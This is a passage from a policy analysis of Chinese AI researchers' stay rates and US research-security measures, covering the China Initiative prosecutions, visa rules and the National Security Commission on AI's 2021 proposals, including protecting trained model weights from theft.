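The best later evidence on established researchers comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2025. It used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

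This study follows the same people through the period when many expected an exodus, so it fills the gap left by the 2022 study. Although the sample is small and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, the result is hard to reconcile with mass departure. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

Of the ten who left for China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Yang's case supports the view that a few people can matter a great deal, but it did not involve theft. He had published research in the United States and took home skills that US law allowed people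 to use anywhere.

Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about people who never came to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading authors who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. A stay rate excludes students who choose Tsinghua University over Stanford, so it can remain high while the United States attracts fewer of the best students.

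A study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American investors and officials in January 2025, supports the same conclusion. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up the researchers named on the company's first five papers. They found past or present workplaces for 201 people. Of these, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

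Zegart and Johnston concluded that American universities were training researchers who then went home. Their data cannot show how often that happens, because they started from the staff of a Chinese company. In the example of 100 graduates, someone who looked only at laboratories in China would find the 9 who returned and miss the 91 who stayed.

The American ties are also doubtful. OpenAlex can confuse people who share a name, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. Zegart and Johnston also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States during his career, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. If many of the American ties belong to other people, DeepSeek's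 staff were even more home-grown than the study found, and the United States trained fewer of them.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covered 356 authors and found similar results. Of the 271 whose workplaces were known, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. About 70 percent of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, but this figure too comes only from people who wrote papers for DeepSeek.

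Other reports from 2026 suggest that returns have become more common. The Business Times' *归国者* ("Returnees") cites The Economist's count of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. The share who had gone back to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Carnegie's result because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had positions in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's count also includes younger researchers and those who had studied in other countries. Established researchers may have stayed while more new graduates went home.

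Recruitment firms also counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), a Greek report on returning scientists. Recruiters do not see every move, and they benefit from talk of a trend. Thirty people are also a tiny part of the American AI workforce. But they include Wu Yonghui, who had helped develop Google's Gemini models and went to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, as Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reported in May. Such people know how a leading company trains its models, which few new graduates do, but a count of departures gives both equal weight.

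China has had much less success with foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Chinese government also fears leaks. Since early 2025, it has advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Business Times.

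## The dispute over research security at universities

Stay rates show where researchers live, but not whether they also work for someone in China. Investigators for the US Senate and advisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF) both examined that question in late 2019. They agreed that some scientists were hiding foreign jobs and money, but disagreed about whether the government should also restrict open research. Over the next two years, the government limited visas and tightened disclosure rules, while the Justice Department prosecuted researchers for concealing ties to China.

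### The Senate's evidence on talent contracts

In November 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, led the subcommittee, and Tom Carper was its senior Democrat. Their staff examined how seven federal agencies had dealt with Chinese talent recruitment programmes and obtained contracts that recruits had signed.

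Some of the contracts gave a Chinese institution rights to whatever the recruit discovered, required the recruit to keep the arrangement confidential, or asked for help recruiting others. A scientist with an American grant could not keep the arrangement secret and also answer the grant agency's questions honestly. The staff also described "shadow labs" in China that duplicated a recruit's American research. In one case they described, a researcher at a national laboratory took more than 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China.

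The contracts are good evidence of what Chinese institutions asked for, but not of how many recruits did what they promised. The staff reported that the Thousand Talents Program had recruited about 7,000 people by 2017, but they had only a few detailed cases and could not say how many recruits had passed on anything they should not have.

The subcommittee's criticism of the American agencies was better supported, because it could question the officials responsible. The FBI had taken nearly two years to give grant agencies the details it held on talent programme members. The NSF had barred its own staff from joining such programmes, but not the far larger number of scientists it funded. In 2018, the Commerce Department refused only about 1 percent of applications to share controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States. John Brown, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, told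 the subcommittee that the bureau wished it had acted faster.

The staff recommended that all grant agencies use the same disclosure rules, and that talent programme members receive no federal money unless they revealed the full terms of their contracts. They also wanted the administration to consider updating NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that keeps fundamental research open, and to add limited restrictions on government-funded research. They said little about AI, and their most detailed cases came from medical research and the national laboratories, but a talent programme contract would bind a professor of machine learning in the same way.

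### JASON's case for disclosure

About three weeks later, the NSF released JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). JASON spoke to university leaders, intelligence officials and law enforcement for the study, and put some of its evidence in a classified appendix.

JASON divided foreign influence into rewards, deception, coercion and theft. It saw nothing wrong with rewards in themselves, since American universities also attract foreign scientists with high salaries and new laboratories. It did see a problem when recruits hid the rewards. A secret contract breaks the rules of the recruit's university and lets the foreign institution pressure the recruit by threatening exposure.

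JASON gave the example of a professor who runs one laboratory in the United States on a federal grant and another abroad on foreign money. The professor may use results from the American laboratory to help the foreign one win funding, and the American university gets nothing in return. If both institutions know about both laboratories, they can make sure the projects do not overlap. JASON therefore treated the problem mainly as a conflict of interest. It proposed that the NSF and universities investigate a failure to disclose much as they investigate faked data, with penalties that could include dismissal or a ban on grants.

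Most of the public evidence was thin. JASON cited a co-authorship study that found 188 scholars in the United States with links to foreign military institutions. It also noted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, was finding more undisclosed conflicts, but attributed the rise to closer attention. JASON thought some of what officials had called theft looked like ordinary cooperation between a professor and a former postdoctoral researcher who had set up a laboratory in another country. It concluded that the scale of the problem was "poorly defined". It also wrote that the situation appeared to be getting worse, though that is hard to establish without knowing the earlier scale.

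JASON disagreed with the Senate staff about new limits on fundamental research. It used AI as an example of a field that officials could not separate from other fields, because researchers in biology, chemistry, physics, engineering and the social sciences all use it. A student trained in materials chemistry might take a job in AI a few years later. To control such a field, the government would have to treat every project as restricted until someone reviewed and released it.

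JASON also looked at "controlled unclassified information", an existing category for sensitive material that is not secret. By 2019 the category had 125 subdivisions, from student records to railway safety, and JASON found many of them confusing. It preferred to classify a few narrow subjects and leave the rest open.

The effect on recruitment was another reason for caution. In 2015 American universities had 45,970 foreign full-time graduate students in computer science and 12,539 American ones. A rule that kept foreigners out of AI projects would have removed most of the people available to work on them. Several JASON members had heard of student networks advising applicants not to mention AI, hypersonics or acoustics on their visa forms, apparently for fear of refusal. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that screening by subject can lead honest students to hide what they study.

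For AI in 2019, JASON had the better argument about restrictions. Most new methods were public within months, and many came from companies, which limits on federally funded research would not have covered. JASON's reliance on disclosure has a weakness, because a person who intends to steal will lie on the form. But a false form gives a university or agency grounds to act before it can prove that any research was taken. In March 2020 the NSF accepted all nine of JASON's recommendations and created a post for a head of research security.

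### The 2020 visa proclamation

On 29 May 2020, President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. According to the University of Massachusetts (2020), it applies to people who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt.

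The government did not publish a full list of the organisations, so *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) had to estimate how many students the rule would affect. The obvious candidates for the list were the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties, and others already under US export restrictions. The paper suggested a range of 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, which CSET put at 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who begin American graduate programmes in science and technology each year.

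The true number depends on how consular officers apply the rule. By the autumn of 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm's site. The department recorded 1,964 refusals under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021. That is below CSET's range, but the pandemic had reduced travel, and some students probably did not apply because they expected a refusal.

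The proclamation screens people by the institutions they have been affiliated with. JASON had advised universities and officials to judge Chinese scholars by their individual conduct instead. Screening by institution is quick, and a university that designs missiles is a reasonable place to look for military researchers. But the same rule excludes its graduates in harmless subjects, and it has no effect on an American professor with a secret contract in Wuhan. It also doesn't identify the AI research that matters most. CSET found no authoritative list of the academic fields relevant to military-civil fusion, and the lists of technologies it did find were broad enough to include all of science and engineering.

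The PIE News, which covers international education, cited a Forbes account of a doctoral student working on AI for transport who had been in the United States since 2018. In the fifth year of the programme, the student visited family in China and could not get a visa to return. The American Council on Education told The PIE News that it understood that only a small number of graduate students were affected.

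### Disclosure rules and the proposal for a separate body

On 14 January 2021, six days before leaving office, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which is closer to JASON's approach. It requires agencies that fund research to make applicants report their other jobs, sources of funding and membership of foreign talent programmes. Agencies must also make their forms and penalties more consistent, so that scientists do not face a different definition of a conflict at each agency. Universities and other institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science money must run a research security programme covering computer security, foreign travel, export controls and staff training.

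These rules depend on federal money, which reaches only part of American research. Melissa Flagg and Zachary Arnold of CSET started from this limit in *A New Institutional Approach to Research Security in the United States*, published the same month. They calculated that sources other than the federal government paid for 78 percent of US research and development. Many researchers were also wary of the FBI and would hesitate to call it about a visiting scholar or an odd request for data.

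Flagg and Arnold proposed a clearinghouse that government, universities, companies and charities would lead together, with offices in the main research centres around the country. A laboratory could ask it about a possible partner or report a suspicious approach without triggering a criminal investigation. The arrangement would suit AI because much of the valuable work takes place in companies that do not apply for grants. Its weakness is that the clearinghouse would have no legal power to make companies share information that might embarrass them or help a competitor.

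Congress created something similar in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which required the NSF to support an independent organisation for sharing information on research security. In July 2024 the NSF announced $67 million over five years for the resulting SECURE programme. The University of Washington leads its main centre, which has regional branches, and Texas A&M University runs a second centre, which analyses data. SECURE mainly serves universities and other research institutions, so it covers less of the AI industry than Flagg and Arnold wanted.

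### The China Initiative in court

While agencies were revising their forms, federal prosecutors were already charging people over omissions from the earlier versions. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. Its goals included prosecuting theft of trade secrets, protecting infrastructure from foreign investors, and finding unregistered agents of the Chinese government. Sessions also told prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", including researchers whom China might persuade to pass on technology.

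The initiative led to charges against more than two dozen academics, according to TIME. Most of the cases concerned lies or omissions on grant applications, tax returns or visa forms, and their outcomes varied widely.

| Researcher | What prosecutors alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State University | Hid Chinese jobs and grants while using about $4 million from the NIH | Pleaded guilty in 2020 and received 37 months in prison |
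| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Lied about his Thousand Talents contract and hid income from Wuhan | A jury convicted him in December 2021; he received six months of home confinement and a fine |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a post at a Beijing university from the space agency NASA | A jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Left Chinese ties off a grant application to the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
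| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a job at a university in Fuzhou | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; by July 2024 judges had thrown out all four |
| Kaikai Zhao, Indiana University | Hid military service on a visa application | Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 |

Zhao's case is the closest to AI, because the visa was for study in machine learning and AI. But the charge concerned the visa form, and prosecutors did not accuse Zhao of taking any research. The department dropped the cases against Zhao and four other visiting researchers and students within a few days of each other, after defence lawyers obtained an internal analysis in which the FBI questioned whether the form's wording on military ties was clear. Prosecutors also dropped charges against Chen and Qing Wang of the Cleveland Clinic, bringing the total to seven researchers between July 2021 and January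 2022, and lost the case against Hu.

Several of these cases failed because the disclosure rules were unclear or the omission did not matter to the grant. The Department of Energy had not required Chen to list the ties in question when he applied. An appeals court found that Tao's statement could not have affected any funding decision. JASON had warned in 2019 that researchers often did not know what they had to report, so prosecutors were bringing criminal charges over rules that agencies had not yet made clear.

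Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published the fullest independent count of China Initiative cases in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021. The Justice Department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so the journalists built a database from its press releases and court records. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases included charges under the economic espionage law, which also covers ordinary trade secret theft, while 23 concerned research integrity. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. After the journalists asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its public list.

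Many cases were still open in December 2021, and some defendants were in China and would probably never come to trial, so a conviction rate of a quarter does not mean that the other defendants were innocent. The share of Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias either, because Chinese talent programmes recruited mostly people born in China. A test for bias would compare how often prosecutors pursued Chinese and non-Chinese scientists with similar undisclosed ties, and nobody has published that comparison. The small number of trade secret cases is a stronger criticism of the initiative, because officials gave theft as their reason for starting it.

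In its defence, the department argued that concealment is harmful even if no secret leaves a laboratory. If an agency does not know that a researcher has a second employer, it cannot judge whether it is paying twice for the same work or whether a foreign government will control the results. Zheng's case supports this, because he had received a large amount of public money and tried to leave the country when his employer began asking questions.

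Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review of several months. He said he had found no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, and that real national security concerns had prompted the cases. But he accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. His division would supervise later grant fraud cases and consider whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Prosecutors continued to bring espionage and trade secret cases involving China.

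### Effects on scientists of Chinese descent

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) examined the initiative's wider effect using a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when the initiative was ending. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

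An advocacy group for Asian American scholars had organised the survey, and people who were worried were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may overstate the fear among Chinese American scientists as a whole. Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who gave up an American affiliation for one abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and grew faster after 2018. The initiative cannot account for the whole rise, because China was spending more on recruitment during those years and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment's later study of AI researchers found that most established researchers stayed.

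The work of those who stayed could still be affected. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, studied American life scientists after the NIH began its own investigations in 2018. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Giving more weight to influential papers widened the gap.

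The NIH investigations also show that an administrative process can have severe consequences. The agency wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign support, and left the universities to discipline them. By early 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science*. Few faced criminal charges, so there was usually no public hearing to test the evidence. Treating concealment as misconduct, as JASON proposed, spares researchers the threat of prison, but it still requires clear rules and a fair way to contest accusations.

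### The National Academies on shared platforms

By 2022 the government had several overlapping sets of rules, and the National Academies asked whether it was protecting the right things. Their committee of scientists and former officials argued that older controls suited products with a clear purpose, such as a stealth aircraft, whose design a government could keep secret without holding back the rest of industry. It said newer technologies such as AI are often shared platforms, so restricting them also hurts the American companies and armed forces that build on them.

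The National Academies committee concluded that military uses of AI still needed protection, even where the basic methods did not. It wanted agencies to decide, before awarding each grant or contract, whether the work belonged in an open or a restricted setting. Restricted work could go to a separate laboratory near the campus, so that the rules for one sensitive project would not apply to the whole university. The committee also recommended starting from a specific threat, including who was trying to obtain a technology and how, instead of from a list of critical technologies.

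The committee thought foreign competition came increasingly from countries copying the American system of research and training, and less from theft. This fits China's heavy spending on its own universities. The committee was less convincing when it called AI a technology with few infrastructure barriers. A student adapting a published model in 2022 faced few, but training the largest models already took thousands of scarce chips. The platform argument is strong for published methods and free software, but it does not apply in the same way to something a single company has built at great expense and keeps secret.

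### Disclosure and visa rules in 2026

The disclosure rules have lasted through two changes of president and have become stricter. The CHIPS and Science Act barred members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from working on federally funded research. Its definition covers schemes linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that require members to do such things as hide the arrangement, hand over intellectual property without permission or recruit others. The Senate staff had found much the same terms in the contracts.

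A senior researcher applying to the NSF in 2026 must list foreign posts and funding on a standard form, certify that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, and have taken research security training within the past year. The NIH adopted the same standard forms in January 2026. The larger research security programmes that NSPM-33 called for at universities have taken longer. The White House issued final guidelines only in July 2024, and these gave some universities until about the start of 2027 to comply.

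The NSF has also begun to look more closely at individual projects, as JASON recommended in a later study, according to Research Professional News' *National Science Foundation told it should assess research risks on project-by-project basis*. The NSF started with proposals in quantum science and planned to extend the reviews to other technologies that Congress had listed, including AI. It also planned to fund research on research security. JASON advised that the social sciences would be important to that work, according to COSSA's *JASON Releases Report on NSF’s Pending Research on Research Security Program*. Such studies might eventually provide the figures that the Senate staff and JASON lacked in 2019.

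In September 2025 the House passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have banned federal science funding for researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to foreign adversaries. University associations objected that the ban would punish researchers for ordinary joint papers, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

Proclamation 10043 has no expiry date. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and Trump left it in place when he returned to office. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader plan to revoke the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party connections or were studying in critical fields. The plan could have affected more than 100,000 students if officials had applied it to all 18 fields on the government's list of critical technologies, according to the Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese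 student visas actually work*. Trump moved away from the idea within weeks, during trade talks with China, and in August 2025 he said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

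## The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 final report

The August 2018 defence act that widened the government's powers over investment and exports also created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). When the commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, Proclamation 10043 was nine months old and prosecutors were still bringing cases under the China Initiative. The commissioners combined measures on investment, exports, universities and immigration in a single plan. They also warned briefly about the theft of trained models and proposed ordinary computer security against it.

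### The commissioners and their task

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other members listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* include Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET. The commission's notes on technology protection cite CSET's studies throughout. Several commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing, and a few of the recommendations would have brought those companies business.

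Congress had asked how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission had to examine subjects ranging from research funding and the workforce to ethics and the risks of military use. Theft was relevant mainly to one subject, how to sustain the country's technological advantage.

The commission made recommendations from 2019 onwards, and Congress adopted some of them in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security* puts the number adopted at more than 19 and attributes them to the final report, but the act became law two months before that report, so they must have come from the interim reports.

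The report is more than 700 pages long, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. The report has eight chapters on defence and intelligence and eight on economic and technological competition, mostly with China. Separate "Blueprints for Action" give detailed steps for government departments, sometimes with the text of a law or executive order ready to sign.

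### Protecting too little or too much

*Technology Protection*, NSCAI's published summary of Chapter 14, calls the ability to out-innovate rivals the "dominant component" of any strategy for technological leadership. The commission expected export controls to slow a rival down, and thought the United States would keep its lead only if it used the extra time to invest.

The commission thought that too little protection would give China access to sensitive technology, while too much would hold back American companies and researchers. AI made it harder to choose the right level of protection because many of the components that matter most to national security are also ordinary commercial products. The same graphics processor can train a system to find tanks in satellite images or to recommend films.

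The commission argued for protecting research by citing the familiar estimate that Chinese theft causes losses of $300 billion to $600 billion a year. It also argued for openness, citing stay rates in the United States of 85 to 90 percent among Chinese PhD graduates.

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* for the chapter includes a draft executive order with a test for new export controls. Officials should impose a control only if:

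1. it targets a choke point where it would affect a rival's military strength much more than American industry;
2. it has a clear strategic aim and allows for the time and money the rival would need to make a substitute;
3. allies that can produce the same technology impose it too.

The commission wanted to use export controls sparingly and to screen foreign investment more widely. An export control affects every sale of a listed item, whereas CFIUS can review deals individually and let harmless ones through.

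The commission also doubted that the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury had enough technical staff for either job. The Commerce Department's advisory committee on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020, while the department was trying to define emerging AI. The commission proposed a network of research centres to advise officials, and an AI system to sort licence applications and investment filings by risk. It thought the system might eventually decide cases without human involvement. Past decisions would be poor training data for that, because the government seldom learns whether a deal it approved later led to a leak.

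### Investment and chip-making equipment

Chinese investors who took small stakes in American AI start-ups usually did not have to tell CFIUS, because few AI products were on the export control lists. The commission blamed the Commerce Department, which it said had not identified any emerging or foundational technologies by March 2021. That was a little harsh, because in October 2020 the department had controlled six items that it called emerging technologies, including software for making the most advanced chips. But it had adopted those controls under an agreement with other countries, and it still had no list of its own.

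The commission asked the department to propose lists by the end of 2021. It also wanted Congress to stop making CFIUS depend on those lists. The Treasury would draw up a separate list of "sensitive technologies", and investors from China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea and Syria would have to report every non-controlling investment in them. Investors from allied countries with a good record would get faster treatment.

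Disclosure was a reasonable response to the evidence in Brown and Singh's Pentagon study, which showed that Chinese investors had access to start-ups but not what the investors learned there. It would have given the government its own record of such deals and burdened start-ups much less than a ban would have. It would not have shown whether an investor had passed anything on. An investor could also have put money through a fund in another country, so officials would still have had to find out who was behind each fund.

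The commission's main target for export controls was the machines that make advanced chips, as Carrick Flynn had recommended a year earlier. It wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse nearly all licences to export two kinds of machine to China. One uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. The other, an older type, shines ultraviolet light through a layer of water and can still make fairly advanced chips. China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of chip-making equipment from 2014 to 2018, but none of the largest manufacturers of that equipment was Chinese. The controls would also make it harder for Chinese factories to repair the machines they already had. The commission wanted to keep the United States two generations ahead in advanced chips.

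The commission was more cautious about restricting chips themselves. It feared that sweeping controls would cost American chipmakers so much revenue that they would weaken the country. It proposed that companies selling high-end AI chips to China certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales every quarter. It accepted that such rules would not stop a determined adversary from acquiring technology.

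### Why the commission rejected controls on algorithms

The commission dealt with export controls on AI algorithms in half a sentence. It believed such controls would "likely be ineffective" because the algorithms were already widely available and in commercial use.

This was correct for training methods and free software toolkits, for the reasons Flynn had set out in more detail. But writers at the time also called trained models "algorithms", and the commission's reason does not apply to a model whose owner kept the weights secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

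A control on GPT-3 would have had a mixed result under the commission's three-part test. A single company held the weights, so there was a choke point, but a rival could make a substitute fairly soon. In April 2021, a month after the commission reported, a team from Huawei and several Chinese research institutions announced PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion weights. The team had trained the largest version on much less text than GPT-3, so the two models were not equal, but the lead was clearly not many years.

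Export controls were also a poor way to protect such a model. A licence requirement restrains an owner who wants to sell or share something abroad, but OpenAI had no plans to give GPT-3's weights to anyone in China, and a thief would ignore the requirement. The commission was therefore right about export controls, but it still needed another way to protect secret models from theft.

### Proposals for universities

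The commission added its section on university research in the final draft, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer News, *US doubles down on protecting university research from China* (2021). The commission endorsed disclosure as the basis of research security, as JASON had, and supported the 1985 policy of leaving fundamental research open. It also asked for one standard grant application across all agencies, in a form that computers could check for fraud. The White House had ordered agencies to make their disclosure rules more consistent six weeks earlier.

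The commission also wanted Congress to fund a university centre on research integrity. It would keep databases for checking foreign partners, advise universities on particular risks, train their staff and publish regular studies of foreign influence. It would also investigate research integrity. That last duty could have undermined the others, because universities might hesitate to seek advice from a body that could later investigate them. Flagg and Arnold had designed their clearinghouse to avoid this problem.

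The commission proposed exposing talent programmes by extending the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law that makes people who do political work for foreign governments register with the Justice Department. Anyone involved in recruiting "U.S. nationals" for a foreign talent programme would also have to register. This wording would apparently have exempted a recruiter who approached only Chinese citizens at Stanford, which was a large gap because Chinese talent programmes mostly sought overseas Chinese, many of whom were not American citizens. The commission recognised that Congress would need to define a talent programme carefully to avoid catching ordinary international research grants, and it wanted people to be able to appeal.

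The report also proposed that the Director of National Intelligence publish a searchable database of foreign organisations with a history of improper technology transfer, theft of intellectual property or hacking. Universities could consult it before agreeing to a partnership, and listed organisations could contest their inclusion. The database would have helped universities identify potential partners, since some Chinese military institutions use a second, harmless-sounding name abroad.

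Consular officers would also specially review graduate students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence organisations. The commission presented this as an update to Proclamation 10043, which automatically bars some Chinese applicants. Officers would review applicants from more countries but judge each case separately, and applicants who had deliberately hidden an affiliation would be banned. This would be fairer than the proclamation but slower, and officers would need the time and training to judge what a physicist or programmer planned to work on.

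### The passage on stolen models

On page 503, the commission called protection from hacking perhaps the most important and practical layer of security for American research. It thought this was particularly true of AI, because someone who steals training data or a trained model essentially gets "access to a final product".

This is broadly right for a trained model, as GPT-3 illustrates. At two bytes each, its 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief could have run a copy on about a dozen of the data-centre chips of the time, each with 32 gigabytes of memory. The thief would not have had to repeat the training, which took OpenAI about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If each chip managed 30 trillion operations a second, a thousand chips would need about four months to do that much work.

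Stolen training data saves a thief much less. Someone who took GPT-3's text would still have needed the thousand chips, the four months and engineers able to keep the training run going, and most of the text came from the public web. The commission's comparison makes more sense for narrow systems, where labelling the data is often the expensive part. If analysts have marked every aircraft in a large set of satellite images, a thief with that set needs only a few chips and a published method to train an aircraft detector.

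Someone who steals a model gets a product they can run and adapt, but the weights do not show how the developers built it or how to make a better one.

The commission's response consisted of general measures for organisations that receive federal research money:

- Grant agencies would reward institutions for following the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and require them to show periodically that they followed good practice.
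- Government laboratories would have to encrypt critical data in storage and in transit, with regular audits.
- Institutions would join a network for exchanging warnings about attacks, and the FBI would send them timely information on threats.
- The White House science office would arrange commercial cloud credits so that groups doing sensitive work could store their data securely.

These steps would have given universities needed help against ordinary hackers, but none was designed to protect trained models. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder on that computer, or an employee with access to it, can still copy them. To reduce that risk, a laboratory has to limit who can reach the weights and watch for large transfers out of its network. The standards institute's framework covers access and monitoring in general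 terms, so a careful laboratory could have applied it to weights, but the commission did not tell laboratories to do so.

The proposals also depended on conditions attached to federal grants, so they applied mainly to universities, but the danger the commission had identified was greatest at a few companies. OpenAI, Google and others had paid for their largest models with private money, so grant conditions would have given them little reason to change anything.

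The commission also mentioned stolen models in its first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, which lists "stealing" among the ways to attack an AI system, along with feeding it false data or tricking it into mistakes. The chapter also refers to documented cases of "model replication". An attacker can replicate a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model on them.

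The commission cited a collection of cases that the research organisation MITRE maintains. In one of them, two researchers at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 in 2019, before OpenAI released the full version. They worked from OpenAI's published description and free tools, so this was not theft, and better computer security would not have prevented it.

The commission wrote that engineers usually treated protecting AI systems as an afterthought. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations said they had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. To address this, it recommended that government agencies analyse how someone could attack their AI systems, and that teams of specialists try to break them. These measures would mostly have protected systems the government used. Neither chapter's remedies covered the companies that were training the largest models for commercial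 customers.

### Tighter vetting and more Chinese graduates

The commission proposed stricter checks on some foreign students in Chapter 14, but it also proposed keeping many more foreign students in the country in Chapter 10, *The Talent Competition*. It argued that the United States could not train enough AI experts of its own, and it considered the country's ability to attract foreign experts an advantage that rivals would find harder to copy than money or hardware.

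The commission's boldest proposal was a green card (permanent residence) for every foreigner who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university, had a job offer in one of those fields and passed a security check. According to NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021), the FBI and the intelligence agencies would do the checking, and these green cards would not count towards any limit. The commission also wanted to raise the number of other employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year, and proposed new visas for entrepreneurs and for people working on emerging technologies.

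The commission partly saw this as a way to weaken China. In its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), NSCAI reasoned that the Chinese government would have to choose between losing even more of its best scientists and stopping them from studying in the United States. It also called immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool" for preventing technology transfer, because companies that could not hire foreign experts at home would move research to other countries, including China, where it would be easier to steal.

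Tighter vetting is compatible with more immigration. CSET estimated that even the existing proclamation affected only a minority of new Chinese graduate students in science and technology. A case-by-case review would have let some of that minority in, and most of the students the proclamation did not affect could have graduated and stayed.

The plan is weaker on timing, because the government would check people when they applied for a visa and again after their doctorate, but not while they worked with a company's secrets. A background check can find a degree from a military university, but it is much less likely to identify someone who will copy an employer's files eight years later because of debt, resentment or pressure from a foreign government. The commission said little about how AI companies should limit what their staff could copy.

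The green cards might also have kept fewer extra people than the commission hoped. By its own figures, 85 to 90 of every 100 Chinese PhD graduates already stayed, so the scheme could have kept at most another 10 to 15. The larger benefits would probably have been to attract more students and to free those who stayed from depending on one employer for their visa. Foreign master's graduates, who leave more often, would not have qualified.

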